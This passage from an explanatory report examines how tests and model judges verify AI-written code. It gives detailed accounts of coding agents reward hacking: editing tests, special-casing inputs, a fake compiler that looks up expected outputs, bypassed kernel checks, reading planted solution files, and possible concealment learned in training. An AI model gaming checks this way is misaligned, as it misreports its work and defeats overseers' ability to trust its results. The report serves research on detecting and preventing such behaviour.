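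The number of attempts behind an accepted patch is therefore useful to a reviewer, because a patch that passed on the fortieth attempt deserves more suspicion than one that passed on the first. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found this pattern in mathematics. When human experts rechecked answers that had passed a verifier, a larger share were wrong on problems that had needed more attempts.

The best number of attempts can be larger for some models. With the Code Llama and Command model families, the share of wrong solutions rose much more slowly as attempts increased, so many more attempts were worthwhile when the penalty was low. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

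### What the 2026 replication adds

The strongest model in the 2024 experiments was GPT-4o, and HumanEval problems are far easier than the work that agents do now. Iyengar's replication doesn't settle whether the results hold for current models, because it reanalyses the solutions Stroebl and colleagues released for HumanEval and MBPP, and adds three models from 2024 for contest problems.

The replication measures f, the chance that a wrong solution passes the tests, rather than the share of accepted solutions that are wrong. On HumanEval, f rises with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the finding that a larger share of weaker models' accepted solutions are wrong. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but those it makes are harder for the tests to catch. If Vicuna solved 10% of the problems and GPT-4o 90%, and the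 tests accepted every correct solution, about 12% of Vicuna's accepted solutions would be wrong, compared with 3% of GPT-4o's.

A team that upgrades its model should therefore measure f again, because the old value may be too low. The ceiling may still rise, but by less than the model's higher accuracy alone would suggest.

Iyengar also refines the finding for verifiers that give a score. With a fixed pass mark, 16 of 19 reward models (models trained to score answers) passed a larger share of wrong answers from a larger Llama model than from a smaller one. Iyengar then adjusted the pass mark so that 90% of each Llama model's correct answers passed. After that, only 9 of the 19 passed a larger share of the larger model's wrong answers, about what chance would produce. The scores had shifted upwards for all of the larger model's answers, and the new pass mark corrected for this, a correction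 that isn't possible with a pass-or-fail test.

### Why more judges may not help

Another way to reduce f is to ask several models to judge each candidate and accept it if most of them approve. If three judges each accept 10% of wrong patches and their errors are independent, a majority vote will accept only 2.8% of them. But judges often make the same mistakes.

Iyengar examined the verdicts of eight model judges on answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. On average, a judge accepted 51% of the wrong answers. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 15% of the wrong answers would have been accepted by at least six of the eight judges. The actual share was a third.

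A majority vote strengthens whatever most judges already believe. Let F<sub>1</sub> and T<sub>1</sub> be the chances that a single judge accepts a wrong and a correct candidate, and F<sub>k</sub> and T<sub>k</sub> the chances that a majority of k judges does. Voting lowers the precision ceiling exactly when

F<sub>k</sub>/F<sub>1</sub> > T<sub>k</sub>/T<sub>1</sub>

Voting does harm if it raises the acceptance rate of wrong candidates by a larger factor than that of correct ones. In an example from Iyengar's proof, 60% of wrong answers are convincing enough to fool a judge three times out of four, and the rest fool a judge one time in twenty. A single judge accepts 47% of the wrong answers. A very large panel accepts 60%, because it passes every convincing one and rejects the rest. If 40% of all answers are correct, and the single judge and the panel both accept 90% of those, voting lowers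 the ceiling from 56% to 50%.

To measure the effect of voting on real verdicts, Iyengar compared one judge, picked at random from the eight, with the majority vote of nine such picks. On MATH-500, voting raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, a factor of 1.052, and that of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, a factor of 1.026. It lowered the ceiling on 61% of the problems, but the average ceiling stayed at about 72% and success hardly changed, so the extra judging was mostly wasted.

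On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, voting among the judges cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and slightly raised the acceptance of correct ones. With 64 attempts per question, success rose by 4.8 percentage points. Combining the same judges can therefore be worthwhile on one type of task but not on another, and the only way to find out is to test them on answers known to be right or wrong.

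Other researchers have estimated how many independent judges a panel is really worth. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and used the formula

effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be wrong together.

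Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as correct, but people often disagree about such sentences, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly reports that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. Neither result comes from judging patches, where the judges' errors could be more or less correlated.

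Using several models to generate candidates has the same problem. Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B mostly failed on the same mathematics problems. In Iyengar's analysis, splitting the attempts between them raised success by 1.6 points, compared with about 5 if their failures had been independent.

### When the verifier rejects correct patches

When a test is too narrow for any reasonable patch to pass, t is close to zero for that task, and extra attempts waste the budget at best. If any wrong patch passes the test, nearly everything the scaffold submits will be wrong.

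Brown and colleagues found many faulty tests in standard benchmarks. Of 122 contest problems that came with solutions known to be correct, 35 had at least one such solution that failed the tests. Some problems allowed several correct outputs, but the tests accepted only one. In other cases, a program had generated test inputs that broke the problem's rules, such as a zero where the description specified a positive number.

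In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the tasks had unstable tests, which can give different results when run twice on the same patch. Some occasionally rejected the developers' own repair. Two tasks involved Python sets, which have no fixed order, so a patch that didn't sort the items passed only when they happened to come out in the expected order. Extra attempts make such tests less trustworthy, because each one is another chance for a faulty patch to pass by luck. Running the tests several times on each accepted patch would catch many of these cases.

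When a scaffold makes only one attempt at each bug, rejecting a correct patch leaves that bug unfixed. Iyengar studied patches by the R2E-Gym agent for SWE-bench Verified, using as the verifier a model that estimated how likely each patch was to be correct. Submitting every first attempt fixed 32.5% of the bugs, while submitting only those that scored at least 0.5 fixed 25.1%. In this comparison, a wrong patch counts the same as no patch. But without the filter, the reviewer would also receive a wrong patch for the other 67.5% of the bugs, so the filter may still be worthwhile if reviewing wrong patches takes a lot of work.

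The pass mark that fixed the most bugs depended on the number of attempts. Using no filter was best with one attempt, a lenient filter with two, and a stricter one with four or more. Iyengar's planning method, SPLIT, makes such choices using a pilot, a set of tasks on which someone has already established which attempts are correct. It estimates p, t and f, including how they vary between tasks, and then predicts the success of each way to spend the budget. On new tasks, the best version of SPLIT in each setting came within 0.65 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Every simple rule Iyengar tried, such as always using the strongest model, fell at least 2.5 points short in some setting.

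The advantage was smaller when real tests checked real programs. On contest problems, SPLIT beat the strongest-model rule by 0.3 points, which could be due to chance. The method also needs a pilot that resembles future work. When Iyengar used small pilots of older agents to predict the coverage of newer ones, the forecasts were far too low.

### Filters for training data

Developers also use tests to choose which model-written solutions to train on, and an overly strict filter can make the trained model worse. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on solutions that had passed model-written tests, varying the filter while keeping the amount of training data constant. Requiring solutions to pass two tests instead of one raised the trained model's accuracy by 3 percentage points, but requiring three or four lowered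 it again.

The stricter filters had removed a larger share of the hard problems, where both the solutions and the tests are more likely to contain errors. In a separate comparison, training on a mix with more hard problems gave about 6 points higher accuracy than a mix with more easy ones. When the tests were thorough, keeping solutions that passed 60–80% of them also worked better than requiring 100%. With simple tests, a lower pass mark mainly let in more bad solutions, and accuracy on a difficult benchmark fell by half a point.

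Gureja and colleagues had programmers check 300 of the samples. Of the solutions that had failed the model-written tests, 49% passed tests written by junior experts. The experts' tests may have missed some faults, but the result suggests that the filter was discarding many usable solutions.

Correctness still mattered, as training on a set of solutions that mostly passed their tests gave accuracy 3 points higher than training on a set that mostly failed, for the same problems. Some wrong solutions are acceptable in a training set because each is one example among tens of thousands. A pass mark of 70% would be much harder to justify for a patch about to be merged, where a single failed test may be the only sign of a serious bug.

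## What happens when the model works to pass the check?

A verifier makes more mistakes when a model is working to pass it. The formula for the precision ceiling assumes that f, the chance that a wrong candidate passes, is fixed. This assumption is reasonable if the model writes its candidates without regard to the check and the scaffold only filters them afterwards. It is less reasonable if the model can see the tests and revise its code until they pass, because a revision may get the code past the tests without fixing it.

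With the example verifier from the previous section, the ceiling was 80% for a bug that the model fixes on 30% of attempts. If half of the wrong patches pass instead of a tenth because the model revises them against the tests, and nothing else changes, the ceiling drops to 45%.

Search adds to the problem when it keeps the highest-scoring attempt. Suppose one attempt in a thousand exploits a fault in the scorer and outscores every legitimate attempt. In 2,000 attempts, the chance of at least one such exploit is 86%. A scaffold that keeps the best score will submit an exploit whenever one turns up, while one that picks at random among accepted candidates will seldom do so. Training can make the behaviour last, since reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, including exploits.

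Researchers use the term reward hacking for scoring well on a check without doing what the check was meant to measure. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a required step, and found reward hacking in 0% to 13.9% of runs. Among the DeepSeek models, DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest rate, at 0.6%, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest, at 13.9%. The two had the same initial training, but DeepSeek-R1-Zero's later training relied on reinforcement learning. Their later training differed in other ways too, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole difference. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that using reinforcement learning to train models to reason substantially raised the rate of reward hacking.

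### Three ways to pass without solving the task

Suppose an agent has to write `isLeapYear` and can see two tests, one expecting true for 2024 and the other expecting false for 1900. It could pass both without a correct function in at least three ways:

- It writes a rule that fits the tests but is too narrow, such as accepting years that divide by 4 and not by 100. The function is wrong for 2000.
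- It singles out an input from the tests, by accepting every fourth year except 1900.
- It interferes with the check, for example by changing the second test to expect true.

An agent could write the narrow rule without trying to exploit the tests, since people often make similar mistakes. It is unlikely to single out 1900 or edit a test by accident. Tests on more years would expose both the narrow rule and the special case, but they wouldn't prevent tampering, because an agent that can edit the existing tests can edit the new ones too.

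### Visible and held-out tests in SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far visible tests overstate the quality of an agent's work. The researchers, from Weco AI, had agents build 30 programs from scratch, ranging from a parser for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating system (about 110,000 lines).

Each agent received a written specification, some starter code and a set of visible tests to run as it worked. The visible tests check one feature at a time. For a database, one test might join two tables and another might group rows. The held-out tests combine features, for example in a single query that joins two tables, groups the result and then filters the groups. The specification requires these combinations to work, and the reference version passes both sets. The measure is

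gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

The experiment took about 2,000 runs and cost nearly $39,000. It used OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenCode, an open-source agent that ran several other models. An outer search loop prompted the agent repeatedly and selected which version of the program to build on.

Visible scores were close to 100% in most settings, but held-out scores varied widely. The gap between Claude Code's visible and held-out scores averaged between 43 and 48 percentage points with each of three search methods. Weaker models did about as well as stronger ones on the visible tests but worse on the held-out ones, so someone choosing a model by its visible score would have missed the difference.

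The gap also tended to be larger for larger programs. Zhao and colleagues found that its 90th percentile, the value that only one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size (the abstract gives 28). The fit is loose, with size accounting for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). The largest gap was 21 points among programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000.

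More search didn't remove the typical gap, and in several settings the largest gaps grew as the search went on. In one run, Codex had to write a compiler for the C programming language. At one stage it had a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search rejected it in favor of a 2,900-line program that scored higher by storing the expected results of the visible tests and looking them up. That program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

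### Does the gap measure reward hacking?

Zhao and colleagues count any positive gap as reward hacking, but that label doesn't fit well with what they found when they inspected the programs. Deliberate exploits like the fake compiler were rare. More often, features worked alone but not in combination. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its code for grouping rows couldn't use columns that came from a join. They accept that this wasn't deliberate. A programmer who had never seen the tests could make the same mistake, and a larger program has more features to combine. Difficulty integrating features may therefore explain the gap's growth with code size as much as exploitation does.

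A C compiler written by Claude Opus 4.6 under human supervision supports this reading. Its developers had optimised it against a standard set of compiler tests, not against SpecBench, although about half of SpecBench's held-out tests for this task come from that set. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. In nearly all the failures, it accepted an invalid program, such as one that calls a function with too many arguments. The tests used during its development contained only valid programs. Zhao and colleagues also treat this gap as reward hacking, but it is simpler to call it an untested requirement.

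They also added combined tests to the visible set. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 for one database task, grew by 25 points for the C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks. If the gap existed only because the agents had no reason to make features work together, the extra tests should have narrowed it on every task. A comparison with programs written without access to the visible tests would show more clearly how much of the gap comes from exploiting the tests and how much from the difficulty of the tasks.

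For someone relying on the filter, the result is similar either way, since the test report overstated the program's quality. But the cause matters when choosing a remedy. Protecting the tests from interference would not have fixed the database that couldn't group joined columns.

### Exploited benchmarks for graphics-chip code

A GPU kernel is a routine that runs on a graphics processor, the type of chip that does most AI computation. Making kernels faster seems ideal for automation because speedups are easy to score.

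In February 2025, the company Sakana AI announced a system that optimised GPU kernels, claiming speedups of 10 to 100 times. Outside testers couldn't confirm the speedups. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reports that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that the system had bypassed the correctness check. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company then acknowledged that its system had exploited a fault in the evaluation code "in a number of cases". Once the system bypassed the correctness check, the search rewarded only speed.

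Later projects found the same problem on a larger scale. In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) ran an optimising agent on 235 kernel problems at NVIDIA, and their checks flagged 14.5% of its submissions for reward hacking. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) identified six types of reward hacking during training, including submissions that called the existing routine instead of replacing it. The maintainers of KernelBench, a widely used benchmark for this work, list similar patterns in Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* and have revised their tests in response.

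Longer searches appear to make this worse. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an earlier study by the SpecBench team, agents optimised 43 kernels. The researchers counted a result as reward hacking if the kernel ran faster by itself but didn't speed up the training of a full AI model. The share of tasks with such a result rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. As with SpecBench, the count can include real improvements, because a faster minor kernel may save too little time to show in the full training run.

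### Tests that only a wrong solution can pass

A gap between two test suites can have causes other than cheating, so for *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built tasks whose tests no correct solution could pass. They started from SWE-bench Verified and a set of hard contest problems and had a model alter the tests. In one version, a test expects a wrong value, as if a test for `isLeapYear` required it to return false for 2024. In the other, two tests contradict each other. Zhong and colleagues told agents to follow the written specification, not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. They counted every pass as cheating, so the ideal score was zero.

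GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On the contradictory tasks, OpenAI's o3 passed 49% and Claude Opus 4.1 about 50%. Cheating was much less common on contest problems, where GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of those with one wrong value. Across all the models, feedback and repeated submissions raised the pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on the contradictory ones from 33% to 38%.

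"Cheating" describes what the agent did, but why it did so isn't always clear. In one task, Claude Opus 4.1 had to make database code stop relying on outdated option names, but the altered test required the outdated name to take priority. The agent wrote code that passed the test and said this preserved compatibility with older programs. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether that explanation was an excuse or a misunderstanding.

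*Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* objects that contradictory tasks may show only whether models can exploit a bad specification. The rates on such tasks don't transfer to ordinary work, where most tests can be passed honestly. But bad tests are common enough to matter. A scaffold that requires patches to pass model-written tests will sometimes set an impossible task by accident, because many of those tests are invalid. *EvilGenie* (2025), which gave agents programming problems with opportunities to cheat, found much more reward hacking on the few problems with ambiguous descriptions. Some of these problems accepted only one arbitrary answer out of several that fitted the description.

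Newer models still cheat. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, reran ImpossibleBench with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. The four models cheated on 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks, but at most 2% of the time on EvilGenie. A cheating rate is therefore of little use for judging a model unless it is reported with the task.

### What happens when an honest solution exists?

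Roth and colleagues' own benchmark uses 89 tasks that agents can solve honestly, such as recovering data or repairing a program's configuration. The researchers put the reference solution and the grading tests in a folder the agent could access and recorded whether it opened them. With no added instruction in the prompt, five models opened at least one of the files in 23% to 48% of runs.

Some of this is hard to call cheating, because the prompt didn't forbid looking. The only warning was a note inside the folder, meant to signal that agents shouldn't explore it. In one run, Claude Opus 5 said in its final report that it had read the tests and offered to redo the task without them. However, the monitoring detects only the planted shortcuts, so the models may have used others that nobody recorded.

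Reward hacking seems to depend on how visible the scorer is and how hard the task is. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models' capabilities, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks and about 30% on another, where it could see the entire scoring function. The second set may also have been harder, and the scaffolds differed.

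Roth and colleagues found more hacking on harder tasks, as did Gui (2026) in *Coding or Cheating?*, a small study of 20 difficult tasks. But ImpossibleBench found more cheating on tasks that were easier in their original form. These findings are compatible. An easy task gives the agent little reason to look for a shortcut if an honest solution exists. ImpossibleBench's tasks have no honest solution, and the agent still has to understand the code well enough to get it past the tests, which is easier in a simple task.

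### A score that depends on how cheating is counted

For some models, reward hacking makes evaluation results almost impossible to interpret. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes half of the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than with any public model it had evaluated on the same scaffold. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task disallowed.

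| How METR treated the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

Counting an attempt as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes that it could. Leaving it out avoids both assumptions but left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model was not far more capable than its best competitors.

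All three estimates also depend on detecting the cheating. When a company reports how many of its agents' patches pass the tests, the count may include passes obtained by cheating, and usually no one has checked how the patches passed.

### Keeping the check out of reach

The most direct remedy is to prevent the agent from seeing or changing the check. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating on the SWE-bench tasks fell to almost zero. But agents also did worse on the ordinary versions of the tasks, where running the tests helps them find mistakes. Letting agents read the tests but not edit them restored their performance. This worked well against cheating by Claude Opus 4.1, since Claude models cheated mainly by editing tests. It worked less well for GPT-5 and o3, which cheated in more ways.

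A scaffold can combine the two by showing the agent some tests and holding others back for a final check. The fake C compiler would have failed such a check immediately. The check becomes less reliable if the scaffold keeps sending held-out results to the model or using them to choose between candidates, because the process is then optimizing for those tests too.

Protecting the rest of the environment helps too. Thaman made exploitation harder, for example by blocking access to files that only the grader needed. This cut the rate of reward hacking by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%, and agents completed as many tasks as before. For GPU kernels, *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs the timer and the accuracy check in separate processes that the generated code can't reach. *Kevin* (2025), which trained a model to write kernels, fixed a fault in KernelBench's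 scorer that had let a kernel pass after computing only part of its output.

Making an answer unavailable doesn't stop an agent from looking for it. When Gui removed all traces of the solutions and blocked network access, nearly every model still searched for the answer in some runs. The searches found nothing, but Gui warns that on a developer's own computer the same commands could reach other projects and stored passwords.

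### Clearer instructions and a way to stop

Instructions can greatly reduce cheating, though not equally for every model. On contest problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time when instructed only to implement the specification and leave the tests alone. Adding an instruction to stop and explain any flawed test cut GPT-5's rate to 1% and o3's to 33%. The effect was smaller on the SWE-bench tasks, where the stricter wording reduced GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

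Roth and colleagues varied how much the prompt revealed about the planted files. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each model used them.

| Model | No instruction | General warning against hacking | Warning about leaked information | Told to avoid solutions and tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0 |
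| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

The researchers consider the general warning the most realistic case, because someone who knew about a specific weakness could fix it. That warning roughly halved the rate for four models. Gemini's rate went up, and the model still opened the files in 16.3% of runs after being explicitly told not to.

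Giving the agent an acceptable way to stop also helps. Zhong and colleagues let agents end a task by flagging it for human attention. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, this cut cheating from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, with a fairly small loss of performance on ordinary tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. Maintainers can also learn from such a flag that a test may be wrong, which a patch that passes the test would hide.

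### Inspecting the attempts

A second model can read the record of an attempt and check for reward hacking. In ImpossibleBench, where every pass was known to be a cheat, two Claude models caught 86–89% of the cheats on contest problems. On the longer SWE-bench attempts, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42–50% and Claude Opus 4 caught 57–65%. For example, Claude Opus 4 accepted the argument about compatibility with older programs, although the code contradicted the task. But Zhao and colleagues note that model judges in EvilGenie detected reward hacking better than held-out tests did, so inspection can catch reward hacking that tests miss.

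Having the model review its own work is less dependable. In the earlier study by the SpecBench team, the scaffold sometimes paused the search to ask the model whether it was exploiting the benchmark. On GPU kernels, the best settings reduced reward hacking by about 17 to 19 percentage points, but other settings did not help. On a set of optimisation problems, asking for a review after every large improvement raised the reward hacking rate from 44.1% to 64.8%. The review did not affect the score, so exploits were still rewarded.

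### Training models not to exploit

Developers can also try to train models not to hack, and some newer models do hack less. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less on ImpossibleBench than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. *Reward Hacking* summarises results from another set of impossible coding problems, on which Claude Mythos Preview hacked 37.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 hacked 45.0% of the time. An instruction not to hack reduced these rates to 20.0% and 37.5%, respectively. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of training against hacking, because the models differ in many other ways.

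Thaman found that models with almost no reward hacking on standard tasks did more of it on harder variants, and suggests that their training suppresses it only when they can find an honest solution. That would be a serious limitation for automated software work, where a scaffold makes the most attempts on hard tasks.

Training can also teach a model to hide the behaviour rather than stop it. METR was partly reassured because GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was so easy to see. It also approved of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, which reduces the model's incentive to conceal its intentions. If a later model showed far less misbehaviour, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. It says that distinguishing better behaviour from better concealment would require deep access to a developer's internal systems, which an outside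 test before release doesn't provide.

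## How much of what a reviewer wants do the tests measure?

Tests measure enough to rule out many bad patches, but not enough to identify the ones a reviewer would accept. In the most direct comparison so far, open-source maintainers would have merged only about half of the AI-written patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. Some of the rejected patches had bugs that the tests missed, while others worked but were badly written. Tests also reject some correct patches.

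### What maintainers made of passing patches

For this comparison, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers of projects in the benchmark, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 pull requests that agents had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 bug reports. The agents used five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025.

The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each one. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how close it was to being ready to merge. They knew the patches had passed automated tests. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write any.

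Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR also had the maintainers review 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, though they rated about 85% as at least four-fifths of the way to being mergeable. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If a model passes the tests on 70% of the bugs and maintainers accept its patches for 34%, its adjusted acceptance rate is 34/68, or 50%. The gap between its test pass rate and its acceptance rate then shrinks from 36 percentage points to 20.

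Across the five models, acceptance was 35 points below the test score before this adjustment and 24 points below it afterwards. Among the three projects, the gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so its figure may reflect that person's standards as much as the project's.

The adjustment assumes that inconsistent reviewing lowers the acceptance of AI patches and human patches by the same proportion. It also rests on only 47 patches, so the true baseline could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. The adjusted rate for the model in the example would be 63% with the lowest baseline and 43% with the highest. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

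### Why the maintainers said no

Maintainers chose between three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it didn't fix the reported problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for instance because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. How often they chose each reason varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also more that passed the tests without fixing the problem. Claude Opus 4's acceptance rate was barely higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but on many bugs where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests, maintainers rejected Claude Opus 4's patches only for quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality, on which GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models.

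METR also converted both results into 50% time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. Both estimates are rough because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths.

### How far the result carries

Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the quality problems, so it doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do. The reviewers also lacked the automatic tests and style checks that normally run on a pull request. Some may have recognised the human patches, which were already part of their projects, and that would have raised the human baseline and made the models look worse.

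The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and several generations of models have appeared since. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, study co-author Joel Becker of METR pointed out that even a twofold to tenfold gap closes fast when capabilities double every three to six months.

The study doesn't establish whether the gap is growing. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this difference is significant only at the 10% level. Among models that led the field when they came out, the difference is only 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The gap itself is still about 21 points.

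The closest follow-up with newer models is a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks written by maintainers of 36 open-source projects, who also wrote grading criteria based on their own standards. Some criteria are blockers, which are requirements the maintainer would insist on before merging. A patch that misses a blocker scores zero. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, scoring 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks.

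These scores suggest that newer models still fall short of maintainers' standards, but they don't replicate METR's result. The tasks are deliberately hard, the score is a weighted total rather than an acceptance rate, and tests and a language model, not a maintainer, apply the criteria to each patch. Cognition also has a commercial interest in the field. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, version 2.0 has since replaced this one on Cognition's leaderboard.

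Merge rates on GitHub reflect real decisions, but they are hard to interpret. Research summarised in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) found that most rejected agent pull requests failed because reviewers abandoned them, they duplicated other work, or builds or tests failed. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) concludes from a manual inspection of 717 agent pull requests that outcomes alone don't separate an agent's ability from a project's way of working.

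A merge doesn't prove that a patch was good, either. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged agent pull requests and found that their odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times those of human-written pull requests in the same projects. The pull requests that later needed a fix looked much like the others when they were merged.

### What stronger tests find

Running more of the developers' existing tests could have caught some of the faults that maintainers noticed. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) explains that the benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed in their own repair, and a patch can break things those files don't cover. When the study ran all of the developers' tests on 877 passing patches from three systems, 68 patches (8%) failed, as reported in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, an audit of such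 studies by Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026).

The researchers then compared how each patch and the developers' repair behaved on generated inputs. The behaviour differed for 260 patches, 215 of which had passed all the developers' tests. A difference isn't always a fault, since the right behaviour for an unusual input may be unclear. The researchers inspected 77 suspicious patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but couldn't decide on the other 51.

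In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write tests for code that the official repair affects. GPT-5 then wrote plausible but wrong versions of the repair, as in mutation testing, and added tests to catch them. The researchers ran the new tests on 11,041 patches from the 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified, all of which had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 (20%). The top agent fell to fifth place as its score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%. UTBoost, an earlier project that added model-written tests, had rejected only 105 of the same patches.

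In one task, the web framework Django had to hand a database password to another program through an environment variable, which can hold only text. The official fix converts the password to text first. The original test used a password that was already text, so 25 patches that skipped the conversion passed. They would fail if the password were stored as a number.

Yu and colleagues also examined 100 of the rejected patches. The logic was wrong in 47, and another 35 handled the main case but missed less common ones. Most of the rest had narrower faults, such as using the wrong type of value.

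They call all 2,184 patches incorrect, which overstates the evidence. The new tests come from the official repair and can require its incidental details. The researchers inspected the tests for all 500 tasks, found this problem in 53 tasks, and corrected those tests. Even without those 53 tasks, the new tests rejected 1,683 patches. However, *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) cautions that even the corrected tests may require behaviour not requested in the bug report. The Django request, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention passwords stored as numbers. A maintainer could regard the missing conversion as a bug or the numeric password as the user's mistake.

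Harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests. Yu and colleagues repeated the exercise on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark on which the best agent then scored only 46%. Scores fell by an average of 16 points, compared with 15 on SWE-bench Verified.

Adding tests has limits even when researchers know which patches are wrong. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) began with 484 wrong patches that had passed the tests in SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training agents. The researchers built new tests from inputs that exposed the faults, and discarded any test that also rejected a patch not known to be wrong. The remaining tests caught 264 of the 484. The researchers could add no tests for 81 tasks, usually because every passing patch except the official one was wrong, so they had no second correct patch to check that a new test wasn't too strict.

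In the largest of these studies of SWE-bench Verified, stronger tests removed about a fifth of the passing patches, while the maintainers in METR's study rejected about half. The agents and tasks differ, so the gap between these figures is only a rough estimate of how many patches would pass stronger tests but still be rejected. A large gap is consistent, though, with METR's finding that many patches failed review only because of their quality.

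### Tests that reject correct patches

Tests can also reject correct code, and making them stricter would not fix that. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found that 82 of the tasks (59.4%) had flaws serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible to solve from the description.

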